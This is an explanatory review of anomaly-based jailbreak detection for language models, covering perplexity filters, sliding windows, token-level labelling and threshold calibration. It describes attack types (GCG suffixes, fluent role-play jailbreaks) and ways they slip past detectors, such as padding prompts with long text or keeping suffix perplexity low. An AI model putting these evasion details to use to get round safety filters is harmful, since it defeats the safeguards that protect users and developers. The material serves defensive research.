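# Detecting new jailbreaks without attack examples: anomaly scores from likelihoods and hidden states

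## Jailbreaks, model probabilities and detection without attack examples

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The usual way to build a jailbreak detector is to collect known attacks, label them and train a classifier to tell them from ordinary requests. An anomaly detector instead learns only from ordinary prompts and flags whatever differs from them, in the hope that new attacks will also look unusual. A language model may assign an unusual prompt a low probability, or the prompt may produce unusual values inside the network. Both signals can be computed without attack examples, but a working detector may still need some for choosing a cut-off, a layer and a few other settings.

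### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a probability close to 1 and "marmalade" gets one close to 0. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and a token with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over a text.

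To compute those probabilities, the model first computes a hidden state, which is a vector (a long list of numbers), for every token at every layer. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) write it as $h_t^{(\ell)} \in \mathbb{R}^d$, where $t$ is the token position, $\ell$ is the layer and $d$ is the length of the list. The model then multiplies the final layer's hidden state by a matrix with one row for each item in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1.

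Even a short prompt produces many of these vectors. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses several models, including Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model whose text part has 34 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 1,700 vectors in a single pass, before the model has written any of its answer. A detector has to select which ones to read.

Any language model can compute the probabilities, including a small one unrelated to the protected model. Hidden states usually come from the protected model, so the operator needs access to its internals.

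### Two kinds of jailbreak

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers give models safety training before release to make them reject harmful requests. The model responds to such requests with a refusal message, a sentence or two of apology instead of an answer. A jailbreak typically keeps the harmful request but changes its wording or the text around it so that the model does not refuse.

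One way to jailbreak a model is to add an optimized suffix to the request, which is a string found by an automated search. The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested suffixes of 20 tokens in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Such a suffix is usually a mix of word pieces, brackets and punctuation in no grammatical order, and Jain and colleagues call the typical result gibberish.

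A fluent jailbreak is written in ordinary, readable language, so it need not contain any improbable words. It may be a role-play, a story within a story, or a request presented as work. Young (2025) wrote 145 new test prompts for *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and just over half of them pose as research requests or corporate business.

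The difference is in how the text looks, not how it was produced. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts attacks into five families: manual, optimization-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn. Only optimization-based attacks are typically gibberish, and even some of those are readable. Yi and colleagues describe AutoDAN, an automated search that selects for readability as well as success, so its suffixes make sense to a reader.

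*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) makes a matching distinction for anomalies in general. It separates low-level anomalies, such as typos in a word, from semantic ones, such as a news article posted in the wrong place. A semantic anomaly can be very close to normal data in its raw features. In the paper's example, a dog whose fur resembles a cat's may be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than a cat of another breed is. An optimized suffix is mostly a low-level anomaly, while a fluent jailbreak is a semantic one, if it is an anomaly at all. This is the main reason to look at hidden states as well as the probability of the text.

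### Why leave the attacks out?

A trained classifier learns about attacks only from the examples it is given. Ruff and colleagues point out that a collection of labelled anomalies rarely represents all anomalies, because anything that is not normal counts as one. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to language models in *Trust The Typical*. Defenders have to keep extending their catalogue of old prompt structures because an attacker needs only one new one. In Young's test, the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model (a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations), fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

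These methods help only if attacks look unusual, and whether a given jailbreak does depends on which harmless prompts the detector has seen and on what it measures. Ganguly and colleagues write that jailbreaks are "by definition" out-of-distribution (drawn from a different kind of text than the detector's examples) because they must deviate from natural language. That seems too strong. It fits a gibberish suffix, but a role-play is natural language, and people write harmless role-plays every day.

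Ruff and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that normal data concentrate in a fairly small region, while anomalies may fall anywhere. Some classical methods also implicitly assume that anomalies are spread uniformly over the whole space. But attackers choose their prompts deliberately, and one who suspects a detector can keep rewriting a prompt until it falls in the normal region.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a harmless prompt is unfamiliar. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that detectors fitted only on harmless data tend to confuse a new kind of input with malicious intent. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, accept that the method produces such false alarms, but say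 developers can later add the unusual harmless inputs to the training data so that they no longer count as unusual.

### From reference set to action

Nearly every detector of this family works in the same four steps.

The developer starts with a reference set of harmless prompts, which the detector uses to learn what is normal. Ganguly and colleagues use about 40,000 prompts, taken equally from three public collections of instructions.

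The anomaly score is a number that rises as a prompt differs more from the reference set. Ruff and colleagues describe an ideal version in which normal prompts follow some probability density $p^+(x)$, anomalies are the points where $p^+(x) \le \tau$ for a small $\tau$, and the score is $s(x) = -\log p^+(x)$. Nobody knows $p^+$ for prompts, so each method uses a computable substitute, such as the probability from a language model or a distance between hidden states.

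The detector flags a prompt if its score is above a threshold. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the standard method for setting the threshold, which is to choose the acceptable share $\beta$ of harmless prompts to flag, score a set of harmless prompts, and take the $(1-\beta)$-quantile of those scores. With 1,000 harmless prompts and $\beta = 0.01$, ten of them score above the threshold.

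The system then acts on the flag. Feng and colleagues mention blocking the response or reporting the conversation to the developer for review. Jain and colleagues suggest passing a suspicious prompt to further defences instead of discarding it, so that a false alarm does much less harm.

Two things can go wrong before any attack arrives. First, a reference set drawn from real traffic may contain unnoticed attacks, and Ruff and colleagues warn that such contamination distorts the boundary of the normal region. Someone therefore has to check that the prompts are harmless, which is itself a form of labelling. (Papers disagree on what to call training on normal data only. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) observes that some papers call it "unsupervised", but would itself call it "semi-supervised", a usage Ruff and colleagues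 find confusing.) Second, a quantile threshold controls false alarms only while the traffic resembles the prompts used to compute it. Azov and colleagues choose thresholds that hold false alarms below 0.1%, but say the rate on new data may differ.

### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector scores 100 harmless prompts and 20 attacks as follows.

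| Anomaly score | Harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 12 |

With the threshold at 32, the detector flags 5 harmless prompts and 15 attacks, for a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 75%. Raising the threshold to 42 eliminates the false positives but lowers recall to 60%.

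FPR@95 is instead the false positive rate at a fixed recall, with the threshold just low enough to catch 95% of the attacks. Here, catching 19 of the 20 attacks requires a threshold between 20 and 25, which also flags 20 of the 100 harmless prompts, so FPR@95 is 20%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. The table contains 20 × 100 = 2,000 such pairs, and the attack scores higher in 1,855 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.5 for chance.

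Despite its AUROC of 0.93, this detector either misses a quarter of the attacks or flags many more than one in twenty harmless prompts. Its usefulness also depends on how rare attacks are. If the same 20 attacks arrived among 10,000 harmless prompts, the threshold of 32 would catch 15 of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

All the measures except FPR need labelled attacks, which is fine in an evaluation. But the threshold behind an FPR@95 figure comes from the attack scores, so a developer without attack examples could not have found it.

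### Three degrees of label-freedom

Papers call a detector "unsupervised" or "training-free" for different reasons, so it helps to judge the claim by which steps the developer completed without attack examples.

1. The developer fits the model of normality on harmless prompts only.
2. The developer also sets the threshold on harmless prompts only.
3. The developer also chooses the layer, the window size and the direction of the score without looking at attacks. (A window is a stretch of consecutive tokens that the detector scores together. The direction settles whether high or low values count as suspicious.)

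Many published methods meet only the first.

Jain and colleagues did not train their perplexity filter on attacks. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity among the requests in AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests with no suffixes. The threshold therefore depended on neither jailbreaks nor harmless prompts, and it was not set to keep false alarms at a tolerable rate. The two versions of the filter flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, averaged over five models. Jain and colleagues also compared how well different window lengths caught attacks, and found that ten tokens worked best on average.

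The quantile recipe in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* meets the second degree, since both the detector and its threshold come from harmless data. *TERM* (2026), a jailbreak defence, also sets its threshold on harmless training prompts when comparing warning signals, aiming for an FPR of at most 5%. However, that comparison also uses the training data to determine whether a high or low value of each score indicates an attack, which can't be done with harmless prompts alone.

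A detector must be set to flag either high or low scores, and this binary choice is easy to overlook. Nikolenko and colleagues track how a model's uncertainty about the next token rises or falls along a prompt. Jailbreaks are associated with falling uncertainty on their Llama and Qwen models and with rising uncertainty on Gemma. They describe the analysis as training-free, but they estimated the direction for each model from held-out data and then kept it fixed. Reversing the direction turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20, so a developer who had no attack examples and guessed wrong on Gemma would have built a detector that tends to rate harmless prompts as more suspicious than attacks. Nikolenko and colleagues present their work as a diagnosis of where the signal lies, not as a finished detector.

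Choosing a layer raises the same difficulty, though less visibly. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* ranks layers by how well they separate matched pairs of harmless and malicious prompts, and finds that the middle layers do best. It also tests simple detectors that use layer 16, a middle layer, and are fitted only on harmless samples. The fitting used no attacks, but it's hard to rule out that attacks influenced the choice of layer. The same is largely true when someone picks a middle layer today because earlier papers recommend it.

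Some papers leave it unclear whether a method used attack examples. Ganguly and colleagues state that they trained their models of normality without harmful examples and did not tune thresholds for each benchmark, but they did tune one parameter by "validation accuracy". If the validation set contained only harmless prompts, accuracy would favour whichever setting flagged the fewest, so either the set included harmful examples or the tuning had little useful information.

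The effect of these settings is clearest in the method of Azov and colleagues, which openly uses labels and compares a prompt with both harmless and malicious examples. When they moved it to a new model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, they kept the layer range and other settings from earlier models and recalibrated only the threshold, using validation data that included labelled attacks. This raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On text it went from 0.62 to 0.79, and on images it went from 0.68 to 0.98. The layer range carried over tolerably well, but the threshold had to be reset for the new model.

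Choosing a detector without examples of what it should catch is hard in other fields too. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tried seven label-free strategies for picking among 297 candidate detectors on 39 tasks. None was useful in practice, because the selected detectors did about as well as one good method with random settings. The Mahalanobis detector, a standard way to score hidden states by their distance from the reference data, also originally assumed a validation set of out-of-distribution examples, according to *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021).

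That paper avoids this problem with a fixed rule, using either the next-to-last layer or an equal sum over all layers. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) combines the scores from every layer, so nobody has to choose one. Other researchers tune on artificial anomalies, such as images of pure noise. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that the strength of the noise then becomes another setting to choose.

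## Perplexity of the whole prompt

The simplest anomaly score for a prompt is its perplexity. A filter computes the prompt's average surprisal under a small language model and flags the prompt if the average is too high. This requires no training and no access to the protected model, so it was a natural defence to try when GCG suffixes appeared in 2023. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran one of the first tests in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. The filter caught most of the suffixes but also flagged harmless prompts, and their proposed fix needs labelled attacks.

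### From probabilities to a score

For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Each term in the sum, with its minus sign, is the surprisal of token $x_i$ given the tokens $x_{<i}$ before it.

Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25. Their surprisals, the negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities, are 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 bits. The mean is 1.8 bits, so the perplexity is $2^{1.8}$, or about 3.5. (With natural logarithms, the mean is about 1.25 and the perplexity, now a power of $e$, is the same.) Loosely speaking, the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among 3.5 equally likely tokens at each step.

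The same number comes from multiplying the probabilities. Their product is 1/512, and the fifth root of 512 is about 3.5. Without the root, every long prompt would look improbable, because each further token multiplies the product by a number below 1.

A single unlikely token can raise the perplexity a lot. If the fourth probability were 1/1024 instead of 1/8, that token's surprisal would be 10 bits, the mean would rise to 3.2 bits and the perplexity to 9.2.

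### The filter, step by step

The developer first picks a scoring model, usually GPT-2, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2019. Alon and Kamfonas suggest that GPT-2 is suitable because OpenAI trained it mainly on web pages that people had selected for quality, so ordinary writing gets low perplexity. Scoring takes little compute but adds some delay. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter in its NeMo Guardrails library, reports average times for the larger gpt2-large of 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor and about two seconds on an ordinary processor.

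The scorer then reads the prompt, and the filter averages the surprisals. The first token has nothing before it, so the standard recipe in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* leaves it out of the average. A one-token prompt then has nothing to average, which is probably why Alon and Kamfonas got "NaN" (not a number) for prompts such as "Yes", "Continue" and "thanks". In most programming languages, checking whether NaN is above a threshold returns false, so a filter that blocks prompts whose perplexity is above the threshold would let these prompts through.

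GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the developer has to cut longer prompts into pieces, and the way they are cut affects the perplexity. Hugging Face scored a standard collection of Wikipedia articles with GPT-2-large and got a perplexity of 19.44 with separate pieces, but 16.44 when each piece overlapped the previous one by half, which gave the model more context. A threshold is therefore valid only for one scorer and one way of running it. It also depends on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because a different split changes what the filter averages.

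The last step is to set the threshold. A developer without attacks can use the quantile method on harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas instead found that a threshold of 997 best separated their attacks from their harmless prompts, but this method requires labelled attacks.

### The test on GCG suffixes

Alon and Kamfonas made their attacks by running the published GCG code against Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. They generated 20 suffixes for each of 67 harmful requests, which took 50 hours on one A100 GPU. The set has 1,407 prompts, or 21 per request, so it appears to also include each request once with the starting suffix, a row of 20 exclamation marks that the search gradually replaces.

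Nearly 90% of these prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The prompts that still ended in exclamation marks scored below 18, and Alon and Kamfonas excluded them because they did not work as jailbreaks. All the others scored above 200. For comparison, the Wikipedia text in Hugging Face's example scored below 20, but that text is long and was scored with a larger version of GPT-2.

They also scored 79 jailbreaks written by people to get past GPT-4's safety training. These had low perplexities, much like ordinary prompts.

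The harmless prompts came from seven public collections.

| Collection | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir | 116,862 | Instructions for training chat models |
| Open-Platypus | 24,926 | Science and reasoning questions |
| SQuAD-v2 | 11,873 | A passage and a question about it |
| Code search | 10,000 | Instructions about Python code |
| Puffin | 6,994 | What people typed to GPT-4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | A passage and a yes-or-no question |
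| DocRED | 998 | Passages of several sentences |

Attacks made up less than 1% of the 174,923 prompts. Some of the harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas found that high scores tended to come from single words and short phrases in a conversation, particularly those containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English.

It's hard to say how often the plain filter would raise a false alarm in practice. Only the Puffin prompts, 4% of the total, are messages people typed to a chatbot, and these include the "hi" and "continue" messages. Another 16,000 or so prompts are built around whole passages of prose, which is about the easiest harmless text for a perplexity filter. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data closer to real use would be better. They also summarize the plain filter with an F2 score, which doesn't show the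 false positive rate.

F2 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A detector with 90% recall and 50% precision gets 78%, while one with 50% recall and 90% precision gets 55%. A threshold of 997 maximized this score. On the test data, a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2% and a threshold of 400 scored 83.3%. Raising a threshold can't increase recall, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. A fair number of harmless prompts must therefore have had perplexities between 400 and 1,000, in the same range as some of the attacks.

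### Why short prompts score high

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2-large, a pre-trained language model (PLM), to measure the perplexity of 2,786 texts from well-edited Wikipedia articles. Texts of fewer than 25 tokens mostly scored between 100 and 1,000. Scores fell as texts got longer, and became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Because the texts were all well edited, this drop shows that perplexity depends on a text's length as well as on how strange it is.

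Averaging is part of the reason. The five-token example with the odd token had a perplexity of 9.2. Adding 45 tokens with a mean surprisal of 1.8 bits brings the total to 97 bits over 50 tokens and lowers the perplexity to 3.8, even though the odd token is still there. A very short text has few ordinary tokens to offset one rare name or symbol.

The other part is context. The first few words are hard to predict because little text precedes them, and in a short prompt those words are most of the text. An example from Wang and colleagues separates the two effects quite well. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 on their own, and 60.6 when joined. Averaging alone would give the joined text a perplexity of about 107, given the sentences' lengths. The further drop to 60.6 comes from context, since the name Nero and the subject of the second sentence are much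 easier to predict after the first sentence.

Averaging also explains a pattern in the attack scores. On a plot of perplexity against length with logarithmic axes, the GCG prompts lie close to a downward line, as if longer attacks were less strange. But such a prompt is a readable request $r$ followed by a suffix $s$, and its log-perplexity is just the average of the two parts, weighted by their lengths in tokens:

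$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(r+s) = \frac{t_r \log \mathrm{PPL}(r) + t_s \log \mathrm{PPL}(s \mid r)}{t_r + t_s}$$

Here $\mathrm{PPL}(s \mid r)$ is the perplexity of the suffix given the request. Suppose the request has a mean surprisal of 4 (in natural logarithms) and a 20-token suffix has a mean of 9. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 1,530 if the request has 10 tokens, 665 if it has 20, and 289 if it has 40. The suffix has the same mean surprisal in all three cases, so the decline comes entirely from the length of the request. The windowed filter of Jain and colleagues is meant to avoid this dilution.

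Extra text can lower the score even if it makes no sense. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives the example of a short Chinese sentence whose perplexity fell from 17.21 to 5.85 when a long run of nonsense words was added in front of it. Repetition works particularly well. One sentence in Wang and colleagues' test went from 140.1 to 17.0 when they wrote it twice, because the second copy is easy to predict from the first. The 20 exclamation marks in the GCG starting suffix look odd to a person but scored low for the same reason. After the first few, another exclamation mark is the most likely next token.

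### Adding length to the filter

The high-scoring harmless prompts were often very short, while a GCG prompt has to be fairly long because it contains a complete request as well as a suffix. A harmless prompt and a GCG prompt with the same perplexity can therefore be easy to tell apart by length.

Alon and Kamfonas used this by training a classifier on two numbers, the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They built it with Light-GBM, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on half of the attacks and 70% of the harmless prompts, set the cut-off on a separate validation set, again to maximize F2, and tested it on the rest.

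| F2 on test data | Threshold 400 | Threshold 1,000 | Light-GBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 83.3% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| Without human-written jailbreaks | 87.0% | 91.6% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working-type GCG prompts in the test set, and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

This is a good result on GCG, but the classifier is no longer an anomaly detector in the sense used so far, because it used labelled attacks both to learn where attacks lie and to set its cut-off. It flags prompts about as long and as improbable as those that one search method produced with its default settings. Alon and Kamfonas note that the scores could shift if the search ran for longer.

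Training on labelled examples also did not help the classifier detect human-written jailbreaks, even though roughly half of them were in the training data. These jailbreaks have the same perplexities and lengths as ordinary prompts, so no amount of labelled data would let a classifier separate them using only those two measurements.

A developer could probably get some of the benefit of using prompt length without attack examples by sorting the harmless prompts into bands by length and setting a separate quantile threshold for each band. The filter would then flag a two-word message only if it was improbable for a message of that length. This would require many harmless prompts in every band and may not perform as well as a classifier that has seen the attacks, but neither the score nor the threshold would need labels.

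NVIDIA's library offers two perplexity rules. One scores the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words separately, and flags the prompt if either part has a perplexity above 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that this rule catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts, but it set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50, so the result is little evidence that the rule would catch new suffixes. The false positive rate of 0.04% is more informative, though NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

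The second rule divides the length of the prompt by its perplexity and flags high values, so long, predictable prompts are more suspicious. This is the reverse of the usual perplexity filter. The rule suits role-play jailbreaks, which tend to be long and fluent, but a developer would be unlikely to choose it without having seen some. The default threshold, 89.79, is the mean value over a set of known jailbreaks. It catches 31.19% of them and flags 7.44% of the other prompts. When NVIDIA checked the false alarms by hand, many resembled system instructions (the text a developer writes to tell a chatbot how to behave), and some were mislabelled.

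### Form and meaning

Perplexity measures how predictable a string of tokens is, and harmful requests can be very predictable. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu et al., 2024) gives a small example with GPT-2.

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

The first two sentences have opposite meanings, but the second scores less than twice as high as the first. The third means the same as the first but has a typo, and it scores nearly eight times as high as the first. On its own, the third sentence would exceed the threshold of 997 that worked best against GCG.

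The formula shows how one letter can do this. If GPT-2 splits "goodd" into "good" and "d", and the first word goes unscored as in the standard recipe, the average covers four tokens. The published figures then imply a surprisal of about 13 for the "d", or a probability of roughly one in 470,000. A four-word review has few other tokens to offset that value in the average.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who studied attacks that change a few characters to fool text classifiers, use the example to argue that perplexity is a poor guide to whether a reader would notice a change. The same limitation applies to jailbreaks. Replacing a harmless subject with a dangerous one in a well-written request may hardly change the score, and typos in a harmless question can trigger the filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports no detections in 3,000 checks of fluent jailbreaks,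 although its detector compared tokens within a ten-token window instead of averaging over the whole prompt.

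## Likelihood in windows and token by token

A filter that averages surprisal over a whole prompt can miss a short unreadable suffix attached to a long readable request. Averaging over short windows, or judging each token together with its neighbours, makes GCG suffixes easy to find. But both methods add settings that developers have usually chosen by looking at attacks.

### How length hides a suffix

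A prompt might have 80 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 nats each (a nat is the unit of surprisal under natural logarithms), followed by a 20-token suffix at 9 nats per token. The total is 80 × 3 + 20 × 9 = 420 nats, so the mean is 4.2 nats per token and the perplexity is about 67. Without the suffix, the perplexity would be about 20.

If the attacker pastes in a long article, so that the prompt has 980 ordinary tokens, the mean falls to 3.12 and the perplexity to about 23. Harmless prompts differ in perplexity by far more than the gap between 20 and 23, so no threshold between those values is usable.

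Ten tokens from inside the suffix, scored separately, have a mean surprisal of 9 and a perplexity of about 8,100, no matter how much ordinary text surrounds them.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A windowed filter works as follows.

1. The scoring model processes the prompt once and produces a surprisal $s_i$ for every token, using all the text before it.
2. The filter divides the $n$ tokens into windows of $w$ consecutive tokens.
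3. It averages the surprisals within each window.
4. It takes the highest average as the anomaly score:

$$A_w(x) = \max_j \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1} s_i$$

5. It flags the prompt if the score is above the threshold.

With fixed windows, $j$ takes the values 1, $w+1$, $2w+1$ and so on, so the windows don't overlap. With sliding windows, $j$ takes every value from 1 to $n-w+1$. Sliding adds very little computation, because the filter can update the previous sum by adding the token that enters the window and subtracting the one that leaves. The model runs only once in either case. A window in the middle of a prompt keeps the earlier text as context, so it avoids most of the penalty that makes very short prompts score high, but the penalty still applies to the opening window.

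Fixed windows can miss a short burst of gibberish when a window boundary splits it. If ten tokens at 9 nats straddle two ten-token windows equally, each window holds five of them and five ordinary tokens. Each window's mean is then 6 nats and its perplexity about 400, far below the 8,100 of a window containing only the burst. A sliding filter would find the window that covers the burst exactly. A 20-token suffix doesn't have this problem, since any stretch of at least $2w-1$ tokens (19 here) contains a complete fixed window.

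The window length is harder to choose. Long windows again dilute the suffix's surprisal, while in a very short window one surname or typo can dominate the average. At $w = 1$, the score is the largest surprisal of any single token. The best length depends on the length of the suffix, which a developer without attack examples doesn't know.

### The cost of taking the highest window

A long prompt has more windows, and any one of them can set off the alarm. Suppose a threshold flags 0.1% of harmless windows. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 100 fixed ten-token windows, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one would exceed the threshold is

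$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

A 50-token prompt has five windows and about a 0.5% chance of being flagged. Alon and Kamfonas found that the plain filter tends to flag short harmless prompts, but a windowed filter is more likely to flag long ones because they contain more windows.

Fewer prompts are flagged than the calculation suggests, because real windows aren't independent. Odd text comes in blocks, so a prompt with one odd window often has several. These blocks are still common enough to cause false positives. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, URLs and mathematics as text with naturally high perplexity, and a single block of such text can trigger a windowed filter.

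The cleaner approach is to compute the highest window score for each harmless prompt in the reference set and set the threshold at a quantile of those maxima. This controls the false positive rate per prompt, which is what users experience, and requires no attack examples. It works only if the reference prompts are about as long as real ones. A threshold based on one-line questions will be too low for prompts that contain pasted contracts. Separate thresholds for different prompt lengths would also help here.

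### The 2023 test on five chat models

Jain and colleagues compared a plain perplexity filter with a windowed one on five open chat models of roughly 7 billion parameters. The windowed filter used fixed windows of ten tokens. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts sent to it. The attacks were AdvBench requests with 20-token suffixes that GCG optimized for 500 steps against Vicuna and Guanaco together.

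The plain filter's threshold was the highest value for any whole request among the plain AdvBench requests, and the windowed filter's threshold was the highest value for any single window in those requests. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of general user instructions.

| Model | Attack success, no filter | Attacks passing plain / windowed | Harmless prompts passing plain / windowed |
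|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% / 0% | 88.9% / 85.2% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 0% / 0% | 97.3% / 96.2% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% / 0% | 94.3% / 83.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% / 0% | 95.7% / 97.5% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0% / 0% | 92.4% / 92.9% |
| Average | | | 93.7% / 91.1% |

Both filters caught almost every attack, so windows could add very little on this test. The requests were single sentences, and the suffixes made up a large part of each prompt. Windows would matter more with the pasted article. The windowed filter flagged more harmless prompts than the plain one on Vicuna and Guanaco, and slightly fewer on ChatGLM and MPT. It could flag fewer because each filter had its own threshold.

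Jain and colleagues concluded that perplexity filtering alone is heavy-handed because it rejects about one harmless request in ten, which is too many for a service. Many of these rejections probably result from how they set the threshold.

AdvBench requests are short, similar commands in plain English. Ordinary instructions are more varied and may include tables, code, lists of names or a passage to translate. If the scoring model had given AlpacaEval instructions the same distribution of scores as AdvBench requests, a new instruction would have scored higher than all $n$ calibration prompts with probability about $1/(n+1)$, which is about 1% for $n = 100$ and lower for larger sets. Both filters flagged far more than that, so the calibration set was too narrow to represent harmless traffic.

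Using the maximum also makes the threshold depend on one prompt. A single misspelled prompt in AdvBench could have raised it a lot, and deleting the highest-scoring prompt would have lowered it.

This choice made the detections easier to interpret but the test less realistic. The attacks used requests from the same collection as the calibration set, so the readable part of an attack could not trigger the windowed filter by itself, and every detection had to come from a window containing some of the suffix. The detections are therefore good evidence that the filter responds to suffixes. However, a real developer wouldn't know in advance which requests attackers would make. The way the threshold was set also guarantees that all plain AdvBench requests pass, so that result isn't a finding.

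A developer could instead set the threshold on harmless instructions, accepting 1% false positives. That threshold would be higher and might miss some attacks, though possibly only a few, because the suffixes are so garbled. The developer would still be using a window length chosen with attack examples.

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and tried to keep perplexity low. These attacks could almost always pass the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and with perplexity held that low, they succeeded about as often as the harmful request with no suffix. The researchers took this as a sign that the search methods of 2023 were weak, and warned that better ones might change the result.

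### Labelling each token

Suspicious spans can be any length, so a fixed-length window won't always fit them. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that finds the span's boundaries. It gives each token a label $c_i$, which is 0 for normal text and 1 for part of an attack, choosing the labels that together best explain the whole prompt.

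The detector compares two explanations for each token. If the token is normal, its probability is $p_{0,i}$, which a language model computes from the preceding text. If it belongs to an attack, its probability is $p_{1,i} = 1/|\Sigma|$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of printable tokens. In other words, the detector treats an attack as tokens drawn at random. It then minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i\log p_{1,i}\big] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

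The first sum measures how badly the labels fit the tokens. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$ each time the label changes between neighbouring tokens, which favours unbroken spans. The third adds $\mu$ for every token labelled as an attack, so a negative $\mu$ makes the detector more likely to label tokens as attacks.

Without the penalty for changing labels, a token would count as suspicious whenever its surprisal exceeded $\log|\Sigma| + \mu$. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If all of them counted as printable, $\log|\Sigma|$ would be 10.8, and with the default $\mu = -1$ the threshold would be about 9.8 nats.

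The default penalty is $\lambda = 20$ per label change. Labelling a 20-token suffix with a mean surprisal of 12 nats as an attack improves the fit by 20 × 2.2 = 44 and needs one label change, since the suffix runs to the end of the prompt. The gain exceeds the penalty of 20, so the detector flags the suffix. Flagging a single rare word at 16 nats in the middle of a sentence would gain only 6.2 and need two label changes, for a penalty of 40, so the word stays normal. An ordinary word inside the suffix stays flagged because exempting it would also take two changes.

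These settings would miss the 9-nat suffix from the opening example because it falls below the break-even point, even though a ten-token window would show a perplexity of about 8,100. The detector avoids a fixed window length, but it still has a threshold, which now depends partly on the assumption about what attacks look like.

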